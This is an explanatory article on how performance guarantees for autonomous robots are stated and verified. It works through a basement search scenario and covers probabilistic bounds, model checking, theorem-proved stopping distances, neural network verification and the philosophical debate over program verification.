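# Performance guarantees for autonomous robots in high-consequence missions

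## What a performance guarantee says

A performance guarantee for an autonomous robot is a statement, made before a mission, that the robot will meet a specified criterion under specified conditions, either with certainty or with a given probability. The subject lies between robotics and software verification, which checks whether a program does what its designers require. Guarantees matter most for missions that a robot can attempt only once and where failure would have severe consequences, such as landing on another planet or searching a building for a biological weapon.

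Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Damian Lyons of Fordham University studied the weapon search for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the US military agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. *Getting it Right the First Time* (Arkin, Lyons and colleagues, 2012) describes an invented case in which terrorists have made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that passes easily between people and plan to release it at a New Year's celebration of about a million people. Intelligence places the virus somewhere in the basement of one nearby building. A team of robots must drive up a ramp to the loading dock, enter through a double door, search the rooms along a hallway, and radio the position of anything they find to a human operator. There may be no time for a second try. The researchers ran a simplified version in the basement of their own building, with a small wheeled robot called a Pioneer and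 a red container in place of the weapon.

Before sending the robot, the operator wants to know whether this machine, running this program, will find the container in that basement before time runs out, and what harm it might do on the way. *Getting it right the first time*, a position paper by Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, adds that the operator may know little about the building's layout in advance. A prediction can be useful even when it gives a low chance of success. In *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, O'Brien and Arkin asked 41 people to choose between sending a robot and sending a human team, using a computed prediction of the robot's success. When the prediction was 30 per cent, 23 still sent the robot. Almost everyone who had a short summary of the prediction also consulted the full graph, which showed how the chance of success varied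 with the time limit or the permitted distance from the goal.

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". An autonomous robot is a machine that moves itself or handles objects with some degree of autonomy, and its controller is the hardware and software that govern its behaviour. The controller's information about the world is never exact. Sensor noise is the error that makes two readings of the same wall differ. The laser scanner that Arkin and colleagues chose has a listed error of 15 mm and a maximum range of 8 m. Motion is noisy too. Wheels slip, so a position estimate based on counting wheel turns gradually becomes less accurate.

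To predict what the controller will do, an analyst also needs an environment model, a mathematical or simulated description of the surroundings. For the basement, Arkin and colleagues propose including the floor plan, the size, position and weight of objects such as bins, and the friction of the floor. The operating conditions, which engineers often call the operational design domain, are the real places, weather, tasks and other circumstances for which someone claims the guarantee. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report on robot verification, points out that many deployed systems are reliable only inside such a limited domain.

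### Safety and mission success

"The robot never hits a person" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "The robot finds the hazard in time" describes mission success. Computer scientists class this under liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens. A robot that stays switched off at the foot of the ramp meets the safety property on every run but never completes the mission. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* uses the term "passive safety" for a system that remains safe as long as it takes no action.

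A safety guarantee can therefore be sound and still be useless to the operator in the basement case. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) verified one precise rule for a robot that inspects nuclear sites: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. A parked robot obeys this rule, and so does a robot that drives into a glass door its laser failed to register, because the rule applies only to obstacles the robot detects. The paper states that its claim covers neither the processing of sensor data nor the safety of the whole system.

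Stopping can also cause harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day but sometimes asked for a confirmation check first, and the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. A car that waits at a dark junction avoids one kind of accident, but it fails its passenger, and a street full of stopped cars is dangerous if there is a fire.

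The two kinds of property can conflict. Arkin and colleagues give the example of speed. A faster robot is more likely to meet its deadline but may be less likely to finish without an accident. An operator who receives separate guarantees for safety and success should check that both apply to the same robot at the same speed.

### The parts of a guarantee

A performance guarantee needs a performance criterion, a measurable condition for success. If a vendor tells the operator outside the basement only that "the robot will succeed", nobody can check the claim afterwards, because nobody has agreed what success is. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives a good example of a criterion, for a simulated warehouse robot. The robot has 90 seconds to drive a 12 m route and come to rest at a dock, within 0.10 m and 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of the target, and it must never exceed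 0.5 m/s. It counts as at rest once its commands and true speed have stayed below 0.02 m/s for 1.5 seconds. At top speed the route takes 24 seconds, so the deadline leaves about a minute to give way to a worker who crosses the robot's path.

For one leg of the basement search, the vendor might write: *the robot will be inside the room at the end of the hallway within 60 seconds of passing the basement door, without touching a person*. Because this wording covers every basement and every state of the floor, the vendor adds the operating conditions: *in this basement, with the floor dry, the doors open and the battery at least half full*.

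The next problem is the word "will", which claims certainty. *Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems* (Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) shows when a guarantee can be certain. If there is no uncertainty in the program, the sensors, the motors or the surroundings, the robot either always meets its criterion or never does, and a yes or no is a complete answer. If there is rough ground in unknown places, some runs will be slower than others, and the useful question is what share of a very large number of runs would meet the deadline. The vendor therefore changes "will" to "will, with probability at least 0.86".

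A probability also needs an owner, because a program can be faultless on a robot whose radio fails. Arkin and colleagues write the chance that the whole mission succeeds as a product:

P(mission succeeds) = P(program finishes in time, given that everything else works) × P(everything else works)

"Everything else" includes the hardware, the communication link and the human operator. If four such parts each work with probability 0.98, independently, the probability that all four work is 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. No improvement to the program can raise the mission's probability of success above that. The operator can rely on the vendor's 0.86 for the whole mission only if that figure covers these parts as well as the program.

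Whether the figure needs a confidence level depends on how it was obtained. Suppose the vendor rehearsed this leg 20 times and the robot succeeded every time. Those successes might be partly luck, so a bound inferred from them needs a confidence level, which is how often the method used to produce the bound gives a correct one. If an analyst instead derives the figure entirely from a model, without sample data, it has no confidence level.

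What remains is the assumptions, the things that must be true of the world for the evidence to apply to the real mission. With those in place the vendor's four words have become this:

> When the basement floor is dry, the doors are open and the battery is at least half full, there is at least a 0.86 probability that the robot will be inside the room at the end of the hallway within 60 seconds of passing the basement door, without touching a person. This bound is based on 20 successful rehearsals and has a 95 per cent confidence level. It assumes that the rehearsals were independent, that the software and tyres have not changed since, and that people and objects get in the way no more often than they did in rehearsal.

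Conditions, which determine the missions a guarantee covers, are easy to confuse with assumptions, which the guarantee relies on being true. If a dry floor is a condition, the operator can see that the guarantee doesn't cover a mission on a wet floor. If the floor is dry but a technician has fitted different tyres, the guarantee still covers the mission but may be wrong.

Even this version leaves out what happens in the remaining cases, here up to 14 in 100, a question that Lyons and colleagues raise. One robot might miss its deadline by two seconds, while another with the same probability of success gets stuck halfway down the hall. The difference would matter to an operator who could send people in after a late robot but not past a stuck one.

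### Probability and confidence

The two percentages in the vendor's guarantee measure different things. The 86 per cent is how often the robot would succeed over many runs, while the 95 per cent measures how reliable the method used to infer that figure is.

A robot whose true probability of success is exactly 0.86 has a little under a 5 per cent chance (0.86²⁰) of succeeding 20 times in a row, and a worse robot has a smaller chance. If a vendor claims "at least 0.86" only after 20 straight successes, the 95 per cent confidence in that claim means only that a robot whose true probability is below 0.86 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

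The same 20 rehearsals support other pairs of numbers. At 90 per cent confidence the bound rises to 0.89, and at 99 per cent confidence it falls to 0.79. The robot's chance of success in the basement is the same in all three statements, but a higher bound carries a greater risk of being wrong. Reading "99 per cent confidence" as a 99 per cent chance of finding the weapon is a serious mistake.

Published guarantees often include both numbers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) certifies a region of the robot's possible states as safe and guarantees, with probability at least δ, that at most a fraction ρ of that region violates the safety requirement. Readers need to see ρ and δ separately, because a tiny ρ with a low δ gives little assurance. Terminology also varies. Lyons and colleagues use "performance confidence" to mean the probability that the robot succeeds, not a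 confidence level.

### Abstract and operational guarantees

The vendor could have supported the same 60-second criterion without any rehearsals. If the hallway is 24 m long, the robot's commanded speed is 0.5 m/s, and wheel slip reduces that speed by at most 10 per cent, then the robot moves at 0.45 m/s or faster and arrives within 53.3 seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a model of the robot and the hallway.

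Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give precise names to the two sides of this gap. They write *m* for the model and *x* for material that engineers prepared beforehand, such as training data or calibration logs. The real system is *w*, and the environment it meets in operation is *e*. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property that is either true or false of the model and its prepared material. An operational guarantee, G, is a claim about the real system in its real environment, and observation must be able to prove it false. An assumption, A, is a statement about all four together, which they bundle as *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*). Their formula joins the three:

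(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that if the model has the property and the assumptions hold, the real system has the property too. The property can also be a statement about probability, such as "the model succeeds in at least 86 per cent of runs", because that statement is either true or false.

For the hallway, the guarantee assumes that the real distance is 24 m, that nothing delays the robot, and that slip on the real floor stays under 10 per cent. If a polished floor costs the robot 25 per cent of its speed, it takes 64 seconds and fails, even though the proof is correct. If the loss is 15 per cent, the robot arrives in about 56 seconds and succeeds, even though the assumption was false. A false assumption therefore removes the reason for believing the guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the robot will fail.

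Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be able to turn out either true or false. They reject phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation would count against them. One of their examples is "no distribution shift", the assumption that what the robot observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to train and calibrate it. Engineers can test this assumption, and a camera system calibrated in bright offices would very likely fail the test in a dim basement.

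### Prediction and promise

In everyday commerce, a guarantee is usually a promise to compensate. A manufacturer who guarantees a washing machine for five years promises to repair or replace it if it breaks. The manufacturer can do this even though some machines will break, because the price covers them. A robot vendor could do the same. If one mission in ten destroys a $100,000 robot, charging $10,000 per mission pays for the replacements on average. The promise moves the cost of failure from the buyer to the seller but doesn't change the chance of failure.

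A guarantee that pays out on failure is sensible when money can make up for the loss. Jiang, Arkin and Lyons (2013) warn that failure in a counter-weapons mission can have catastrophic consequences. If the result were an epidemic, a refund on the robot would not make up for the harm, and no vendor could cover the full cost. The vendor's willingness to offer a guarantee is still weak evidence that the robot is reliable, since a company that expected to pay out often would charge more or decline. But if the payout is capped at the robot's price, the guarantee gives the vendor no added reason to guard against larger losses.

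The operator therefore needs a prediction and grounds for believing it. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) distinguishes a robot's capabilities from the evidence that justifies relying on it under stated conditions, and notes that formal reasoning and practical trials support different claims.

A proof shows that a property holds in every case a model allows, as the hallway calculation did for every amount of slip up to 10 per cent. It does not cover cases outside the model.

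Statistical assurance is a bound on how often a robot fails, inferred from a sample of trials and stated with a confidence level. The vendor who rehearsed 20 times needed no model of the floor or the wheels, but the bound applies only to missions that resemble the rehearsals.

Simulation evidence comes from running the robot's software in a simulated world, where an engineer can test it in thousands of basements without endangering anyone. Its value depends on the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between the robot's performance in simulation and in reality.

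## What a mathematical proof can show about a robot

The hallway calculation covers every amount of wheel slip from 0 to 10 per cent, which no series of test runs could do, because that range contains infinitely many values and each run tries only one. Even after a thousand successful runs, the next one, at 7.3 per cent slip, might still fail. The calculation can cover the whole range because it uses a minimum speed that holds for every value in it.

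*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) compares testing and proof for robots that avoid obstacles. A tester runs one version of the software with particular numbers, such as a top speed of 2 m/s, while a proof can leave the top speed as a symbol, V, and hold for every value of V.

Computer scientists call the use of such proofs formal verification. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied methods of this kind to robots. Model checking appeared in 130 of them and theorem proving in 18. The reviewers searched for both methods by name, so the survey can't show how common they are compared with methods outside its search terms.

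### Model checking

Model checking is a search through everything that a simplified version of a program, called a model, can do. A state is a complete description of the model at one moment, and a transition is a step the model allows from one state to another.

Suppose the basement robot is always doing one of four things: searching, sending a report, driving back, or waiting at the dock when finished. Its radio link is either up or down, and the operator either has the report or doesn't. Each combination is a state, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. If the robot is sending and the link is up, then in the next state the operator has the report. If the link is down, the robot tries again, and the link may or may not be back by then.

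The engineer writes the requirements in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. G means "always" and F means "now or at some later point". Two requirements for the robot might be:

- G ¬(driving back ∧ ¬report received): the robot never drives back before the operator has the report.
- G (sending → F report received): whenever the robot is sending, the operator eventually gets the report.

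To check the first requirement, the program begins at the starting state and lists every state the robot could reach in one step. It does the same for each new state until no new ones appear. The list then contains every state the model can enter. If none of them has the robot driving back before it has reported, the requirement holds for runs of any length. If one does, the path to it is a counterexample, a sequence of events that the engineer can replay.

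The second requirement concerns success, and a run can break it only by going on forever. In a model with finitely many states, an endless run must revisit a state. The checker therefore looks for a loop in which the robot keeps sending and the operator never receives anything. It finds one because the model allows the link to stay down forever. The engineer could add an assumption that the link always returns, or could reprogram the robot to drive back towards the dock until it has a signal. The checker would find that the new program breaks the first requirement.

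Mathematical proof suits the part of a robot that chooses what to do next. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant in a house full of sensors at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules control its movement, speech and lights, and researchers used model checking to verify properties of the decisions those rules produce. Such a result covers which action the robot selects, but not whether its wheels then carry it to the right place.

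### Theorem proving and the stopping distance

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite list of states describes them exactly. The software makes decisions at separate moments, and the robot keeps moving between them. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system.

One way to verify a hybrid system is to derive the required property from its equations, while software called a theorem prover checks that each step follows logically. Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera. In its notation, F → [α]G means that if F is true at the start, then G is true after every possible run of the program α. With angled brackets, ⟨α⟩, G only has to be true after at least one run. The program α can leave choices open, for example by allowing any steering angle within a limit, so one proof covers every controller that stays within that limit.

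In the simplest case, a robot moving at speed v must stop before it reaches a fixed obstacle. Its brakes slow it at a rate of at least b, its motor speeds it up at a rate of at most A, and its controller may take up to e seconds to make a new decision. The problem is to find how large the gap to the obstacle must be for the robot to accelerate now and still be able to stop in time.

The worst case is a robot that accelerates for the full e seconds and only then brakes. While it accelerates, its speed rises from v to v + Ae, and it covers

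ev + Ae²/2.

A robot that brakes from speed s at rate b takes s/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is s/2, so it covers s²/2b. Here s is v + Ae, and the braking distance is

(v + Ae)²/2b = v²/2b + (A/b)(ev + Ae²/2).

Adding the two distances gives the condition for accelerating safely:

gap > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

The first term is the distance the robot would need to stop if it braked immediately, and the second is the distance the delay could add.

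A robot moving at v = 1 m/s, with braking b = 2 m/s², acceleration A = 1 m/s² and reaction time e = 0.1 s, covers 0.105 m before it can react. By then it is moving at 1.1 m/s and needs another 0.3025 m to brake, for a total of about 0.41 m. Halving the reaction time reduces this total to 0.33 m, while doubling the initial speed to 2 m/s increases it to 1.31 m.

The robot has to pass this test only before it accelerates or chooses a new curve, because the model always allows it to brake. If the example robot is 0.35 m from a wall, it is not allowed to accelerate, but it can still stop before hitting the wall because it needs 0.25 m to brake from 1 m/s.

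The arithmetic so far covers one decision, but a robot may make thousands per mission. To cover them all, the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Here the invariant is gap > v²/2b, which means that the robot could still stop in time if it braked now. It is true at the start because the robot is stationary and away from the obstacle. When the robot brakes, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant stays true. The robot accelerates only after checking for the larger gap, which leaves enough room to stop when the e seconds are over. No decision can therefore make the invariant false, and while the invariant is true, the gap is greater than zero and the robot has not touched the obstacle.

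The full proof also covers steering. A robot on a curve ends up no further from its starting point than one that drives the same distance in a straight line, so the straight line is the worst case. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure the gap between robot and obstacle along the x and y axes of the floor and use the larger distance. This makes the robot more cautious than necessary. If the obstacle lies at 45 degrees to the axes, the example robot must keep 0.58 m away instead of 0.41 m.

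The formula is a special case of an earlier result for moving obstacles, which Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer published in 2013 in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*. An obstacle that approaches at a speed of up to V can cover V(e + (v + Ae)/b) while the robot is reacting and braking, so the robot must add that distance to the gap. If a person walks towards the example robot at 1 m/s, the required gap rises from 0.41 m to 1.06 m. The guarantee is also weaker. The proof shows only that the robot never collides while it is moving, because the robot can't prevent someone from walking into it after it stops. The researchers call this passive safety, a term used differently in the workshop report.

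A proof can account for some uncertainty. If the robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by 5 cm, the required gap grows by 5 cm. If a slippery floor can halve the braking rate, the required gap for a fixed obstacle rises from 0.41 m to 0.71 m. These results hold only if the engineer's bounds on the error and the slip are large enough.

Theorem provers can also establish mission success. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot driving in a straight line to a goal always arrives before a deadline, provided that the deadline is long enough. For a robot that starts from rest, cruises at speed c and has a distance d to cover, the condition is

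deadline > c/A + d/c + c/b + e.

The terms allow for speeding up, driving, stopping and reacting to the command. With the same motor and brakes as before, a cruising speed of 0.5 m/s and a 24 m hallway, the deadline must be longer than 48.9 seconds, so a 60-second deadline is long enough. The stopping zone must also be more than 11 cm long, or the robot might overshoot it.

This proof assumes an empty hallway with no wheel slip. When the researchers added a vehicle that crosses the robot's path at an intersection, they had to assume that the vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. Otherwise it could park in the intersection forever, and no controller could get the robot across. A safety proof can allow for hostile behaviour because the robot can respond by stopping, but a proof that the robot will succeed usually has to rule some of that behaviour out.

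### Barrier certificates and reachability analysis

The invariant from the stopping example can be rewritten as a barrier certificate, a function whose value separates the states that a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Call the gap d and define

B = v²/2b − d.

A function B is a barrier certificate if it is negative in every starting state, zero or positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. For a robot braking toward an obstacle, B can be the robot's stopping distance minus its distance d from the obstacle, or v²/(2b) − d, where v is the robot's speed and b is its deceleration. The robot starts with more room than it needs to stop, so B is negative. In a collision d is zero, so B can't be negative. While the robot brakes, v falls at rate b and d falls at rate v, so B changes at a rate of −v + v = 0. B therefore stays negative, and the robot never hits the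 obstacle.

The engineer didn't need to work out where the robot would be at any particular time, which is very useful for systems whose equations of motion have no simple solution. The difficulty is finding B. Software can search for one among, say, all polynomials up to a certain degree, but if the search fails, the system may still be safe.

Reachability analysis works more directly, by calculating everywhere the system could be at each moment. Suppose the basement robot starts somewhere in the first 0.1 m of the hallway and moves at between 0.45 and 0.5 m/s. After 10 seconds it must be between 4.5 and 5.1 m along, and after 40 seconds between 18 and 20.1 m. If a hole in the floor begins at 21 m, the robot can't have reached it by then.

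When a robot turns, the exact set of positions it could occupy soon has a complicated shape. Reachability tools replace that set with a simpler shape that encloses it. If the enclosure never touches an obstacle, neither does the robot. If it does touch one, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely in the extra space that the simpler shape added.

The extra space can also build up from one step to the next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in which research groups try their tools on the same set of problems. In one problem, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another craft. The spacecraft appeared stable in simulations, but the enclosure computed by CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, grew so large that CORA could neither prove nor disprove that the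 spacecraft would stay below the limit.

### Undecidability and state explosion

No verification program can give a correct answer for every robot program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes. The same limit applies to robots, because a robot can be built to run any given program while standing still, then drive into a wall as soon as the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether such a robot hits the wall would also determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

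Motion can make a problem undecidable even when the software is trivial. Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli showed this in 1995 for a point that moves through three-dimensional space in straight lines and changes direction whenever it crosses one of a fixed set of planes. No algorithm can always determine whether the point will reach a given place, although one exists for the same kind of motion in two dimensions.

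Undecidability rules out a universal method, but engineers can still verify many individual programs. One way is to use a class of models for which an algorithm always gives an answer. Models with finitely many states are one such class, which is why model checking works. Timed automata are another. They add clocks that the program can reset and compare with whole numbers. A timed automaton can model a program that waits at most five seconds at each door, but it can't fully model a robot whose speed depends on wheel slip.

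A person can also supply the difficult part of the proof. Mitsch and colleagues gave KeYmaera the invariants, and it then completed 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. The remaining arithmetic involved only addition and multiplication of real numbers, and an algorithm can always determine whether such statements are true. Sines and cosines would have made the arithmetic undecidable, so they described the robot's heading with two extra variables instead.

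Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long to run. Each yes-or-no variable that an engineer adds to a model doubles the number of possible states, a problem known as state explosion. A model that divides a 24 m by 2 m hallway into 10 cm squares has 4,800 positions. With 36 headings and 10 speeds, one robot has about 1.7 million states, and a checker that examines a million states per second would finish in under two seconds. Two robots have about 3 trillion joint states, which would take about 35 days to check, and three robots would take more than 160,000 years.

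Model checkers reduce the work by grouping states whose differences don't affect the property, or by using a formula to represent a large set of states at once. An engineer can also choose larger squares, but must then treat a square that is partly wall as all wall, so the checker may report collisions that could never happen. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that state explosion may be one reason for the recent increase in the use of theorem proving for robots.

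### Neural networks

Many robots use neural networks to interpret camera images or choose their movements. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. No engineer has written down what the network should do for each input, so there is often no complete specification to verify it against. A verifier can instead prove the narrower property that a limited change in the input causes only a limited change in the output.

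To check a network that labels photographs, an engineer might choose one photograph and let the brightness of each pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every picture within those limits the same label. There are too many pictures to test one at a time, so the verifier calculates bounds on the output of each layer in turn.

A very small network shows how this works. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Consider

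f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The aim is to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. Each unit has an output between 0 and 1, so simple addition gives an upper bound of 2, which isn't good enough. The two units can't both be positive, however. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, one unit is always zero in each half and the bound falls to 1, which proves the property.

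Splitting also makes large networks difficult to verify. A network with 300 such units could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, good bounds remove nearly all of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the problems that verification tools faced in 2025. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and served only to test the tools for bugs. One with 275 parameters was part of a stability problem for a small drone. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, had 138 million. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems changed a single pixel, while others changed all 150,528 input values. The organisers chose these networks, and a tool could run out of time on any of them.

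The most relevant set for the basement robot is probably MetaRoom, in which networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise 20 labels in indoor scenes. The tools had to prove that the label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly. Such a proof covers only small movements around one known camera position, so it doesn't apply to a room the robot has never seen.

A proof that a network keeps its label under small changes to an image does not show that the label is right. Two of the networks in the competition were small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and they labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

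Verification tools can also have faults. A tool in the competition earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. One set of problems consisted entirely of false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find, so any tool that reported a proof of one almost certainly had a bug.

A robot's controller raises a further difficulty, because each output changes the robot's position and therefore the next input. Sasaki and colleagues' 2026 exercise tests this whole loop, with much smaller networks. One controller has a single hidden layer of 500 units, and another, for a simulated drone, has three hidden layers of 64 units each. CORA attempted 23 problems and proved 14 properties, found violations of 7, and reached no conclusion on 2. One of the 14 proofs, for a cart balancing a pole, covered a smaller range of starting states than the organisers had specified. None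 of the proofs covered more than 20 seconds of motion, which is shorter than the robot's trip down the hallway.

The training method can make a controller easier to verify. In one problem, a simulated robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and finish in a goal area. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole regions of possible states. Both controllers had the same number of layers and units.

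### What engineers have verified

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, that warn pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The version for large aircraft takes its advice from a huge table that an optimisation program calculated in advance. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of the positions and speeds at which each type of advice is safe, assuming, among other things, that the pilot responds within a set time. They compared these conditions with the table then in use and found cases where its advice conflicted with them. These conflicts were possible faults in the real system, which the proof did not certify as a whole.

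Other verification results labelled "ACAS" concern different software. Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 competition includes 45 neural networks from ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units and five inputs. The 186 problems cover ten properties of the networks' advice. When researchers first attempted these problems, some runs took days and others never finished, whereas the competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

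Those tests examine one piece of advice at a time. VerticalCAS, a neural variant of ACAS X in Sasaki and colleagues' exercise, covers ten seconds of an encounter in which the other aircraft starts about 130 feet below. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. CORA proved that they would when the upper aircraft was already descending at 19.5 feet per second. At 28.5 feet per second, it found violations even when the pilot responded with the middle of the allowed accelerations.

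A robot could directly run verified software such as the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of memory each program can use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines of C, always behaves as its specification requires. On a robot, such a kernel can prevent a faulty camera program from overwriting the braking program's memory. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code were correct. It also doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel, so a robot whose braking program had the wrong value for b would still hit the wall, even if no other program interfered.

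The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, most of it spent on the proof. That effort may fall sharply, because by November 2026 AI systems could write very long machine-checked proofs. This reduces the human work of finding invariants and filling in proof steps, but it does not remove undecidability or the state explosion in an exhaustive search.

Most robot case studies verify one part of a machine. One paper in Azaiez and colleagues' survey applies model checking to an autonomous wheel loader, which scoops up and carries loose material. Symbolaris' *Case Study* describes a machine-checked proof that a surgical robot's control algorithm is safe for all possible inputs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports verification work on an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables, covering the neural networks that interpret sonar images and some aspects of the complete control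 loop.

The same workshop report describes a robot arm for removing debris from orbit, which must find a suitable place to grip a piece of debris and pull it in without a collision. The engineers wrote 20 precise requirements for a system that already existed, on matters such as the choice of grip and the force applied. They verified the system partly by proof and partly with monitors that checked it as it ran. They also tested it in simulation and on a physical testbed, where hardware limitations exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

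## From the model to the physical robot

The stopping proof assumed that the robot's brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s². Suppose a pipe has leaked in the basement, and the brakes slow the robot by only 0.5 m/s² on the wet floor. The robot is moving at 1 m/s, slightly more than 0.41 m from a person who is standing still, so its controller allows it to accelerate. As before, it covers 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s before it can react, but it now needs another 1.21 m to stop, so the gap should have been 1.32 m. The robot has only about 0.3 m left, so it hits the person at roughly 0.95 m/s.

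The proof is correct, but the theorem applies only to robots that brake at 2 m/s² or more, and on the wet floor this robot brakes less strongly than that. The proof relied on the gap and the calculated stopping distance shrinking together. On the wet floor, each centimetre of travel takes a centimetre off the gap but only a quarter of a centimetre off the stopping distance that the controller calculates with b = 2.

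An engineer could put b = 0.5 into the proof from the start. The robot would then be safe on both floors, but slower. In the middle of a hallway 2 m wide, it would be 1 m from each wall and could not accelerate beyond about 0.85 m/s under the new condition. An oily floor might still reduce the braking below 0.5 m/s², so someone has to examine the robot and the floor to find the right value.

### The argument against absolute verification

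The philosopher James Fetzer argued that this gap between mathematics and machines defeats program verification in principle. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which causes a physical machine to do things. He held that deductive proof suits algorithms but not programs. The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the dispute that followed. From his account, the argument has these steps:

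1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
3. A computer running a program is a physical system, and people learn how physical systems behave from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.
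5. Therefore people who try to obtain such guarantees have little to gain and much to lose.

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility its designers had not foreseen. The people who assessed the alarm doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

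Smith starts from the fact that a computer acts on a model of the world. Every model leaves things out, because one that included everything would be too complicated to use. But the computer's actions take place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. For example, some traffic lights use buried metal detectors to sense waiting vehicles. Their model of traffic suits cars, but a bicycle may contain too little metal to change the light.

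A correctness proof compares a program with a model but does not check the model against the world, and Smith says that no theory of the relationship between model and world exists. A program proved correct may therefore still fail to do what its designers intended. At Thule, a proof based on a specification that ignored the moon would not have prevented the alarm.

### Replies to Fetzer and Smith

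Ten researchers answered Fetzer in an angry letter to the journal that had published him. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), they called his target a straw man, since their field did not promise absolute guarantees about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders.

Hoare wrote that deductive reasoning from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of executing it. When Barwise quoted this sentence, a reader named Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation omitted the phrase "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that the proof is impossible if the word means the physical surroundings. A proof about the description is possible, but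 its usefulness depends on how well the description fits the surroundings.

Other critics objected to the last step of Fetzer's argument. Bevier and two colleagues, whose letter Barwise discusses, argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They said that anyone who rejects that kind of model must reject physical science as well. Barwise agreed that program verification has the same limits as the rest of applied mathematics. Engineers can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be.

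He added the qualification that engineers have good models of computers because they designed them, but much poorer models of the places where computers operate and the people who use them. The robot's processor will probably behave as its designers expect, but they have a poorer model of the leak in the basement, which nobody designed.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Peter Ladkin (1996) replied to Smith that a guarantee can be conditional. A designer can rigorously prove that if the pilot follows the specified procedure, the aircraft meets its requirements, though it is harder to ensure that the pilot follows the procedure. The stopping theorem is also conditional, so it remains true on the wet floor even though it no longer guarantees the safety of the person standing there.

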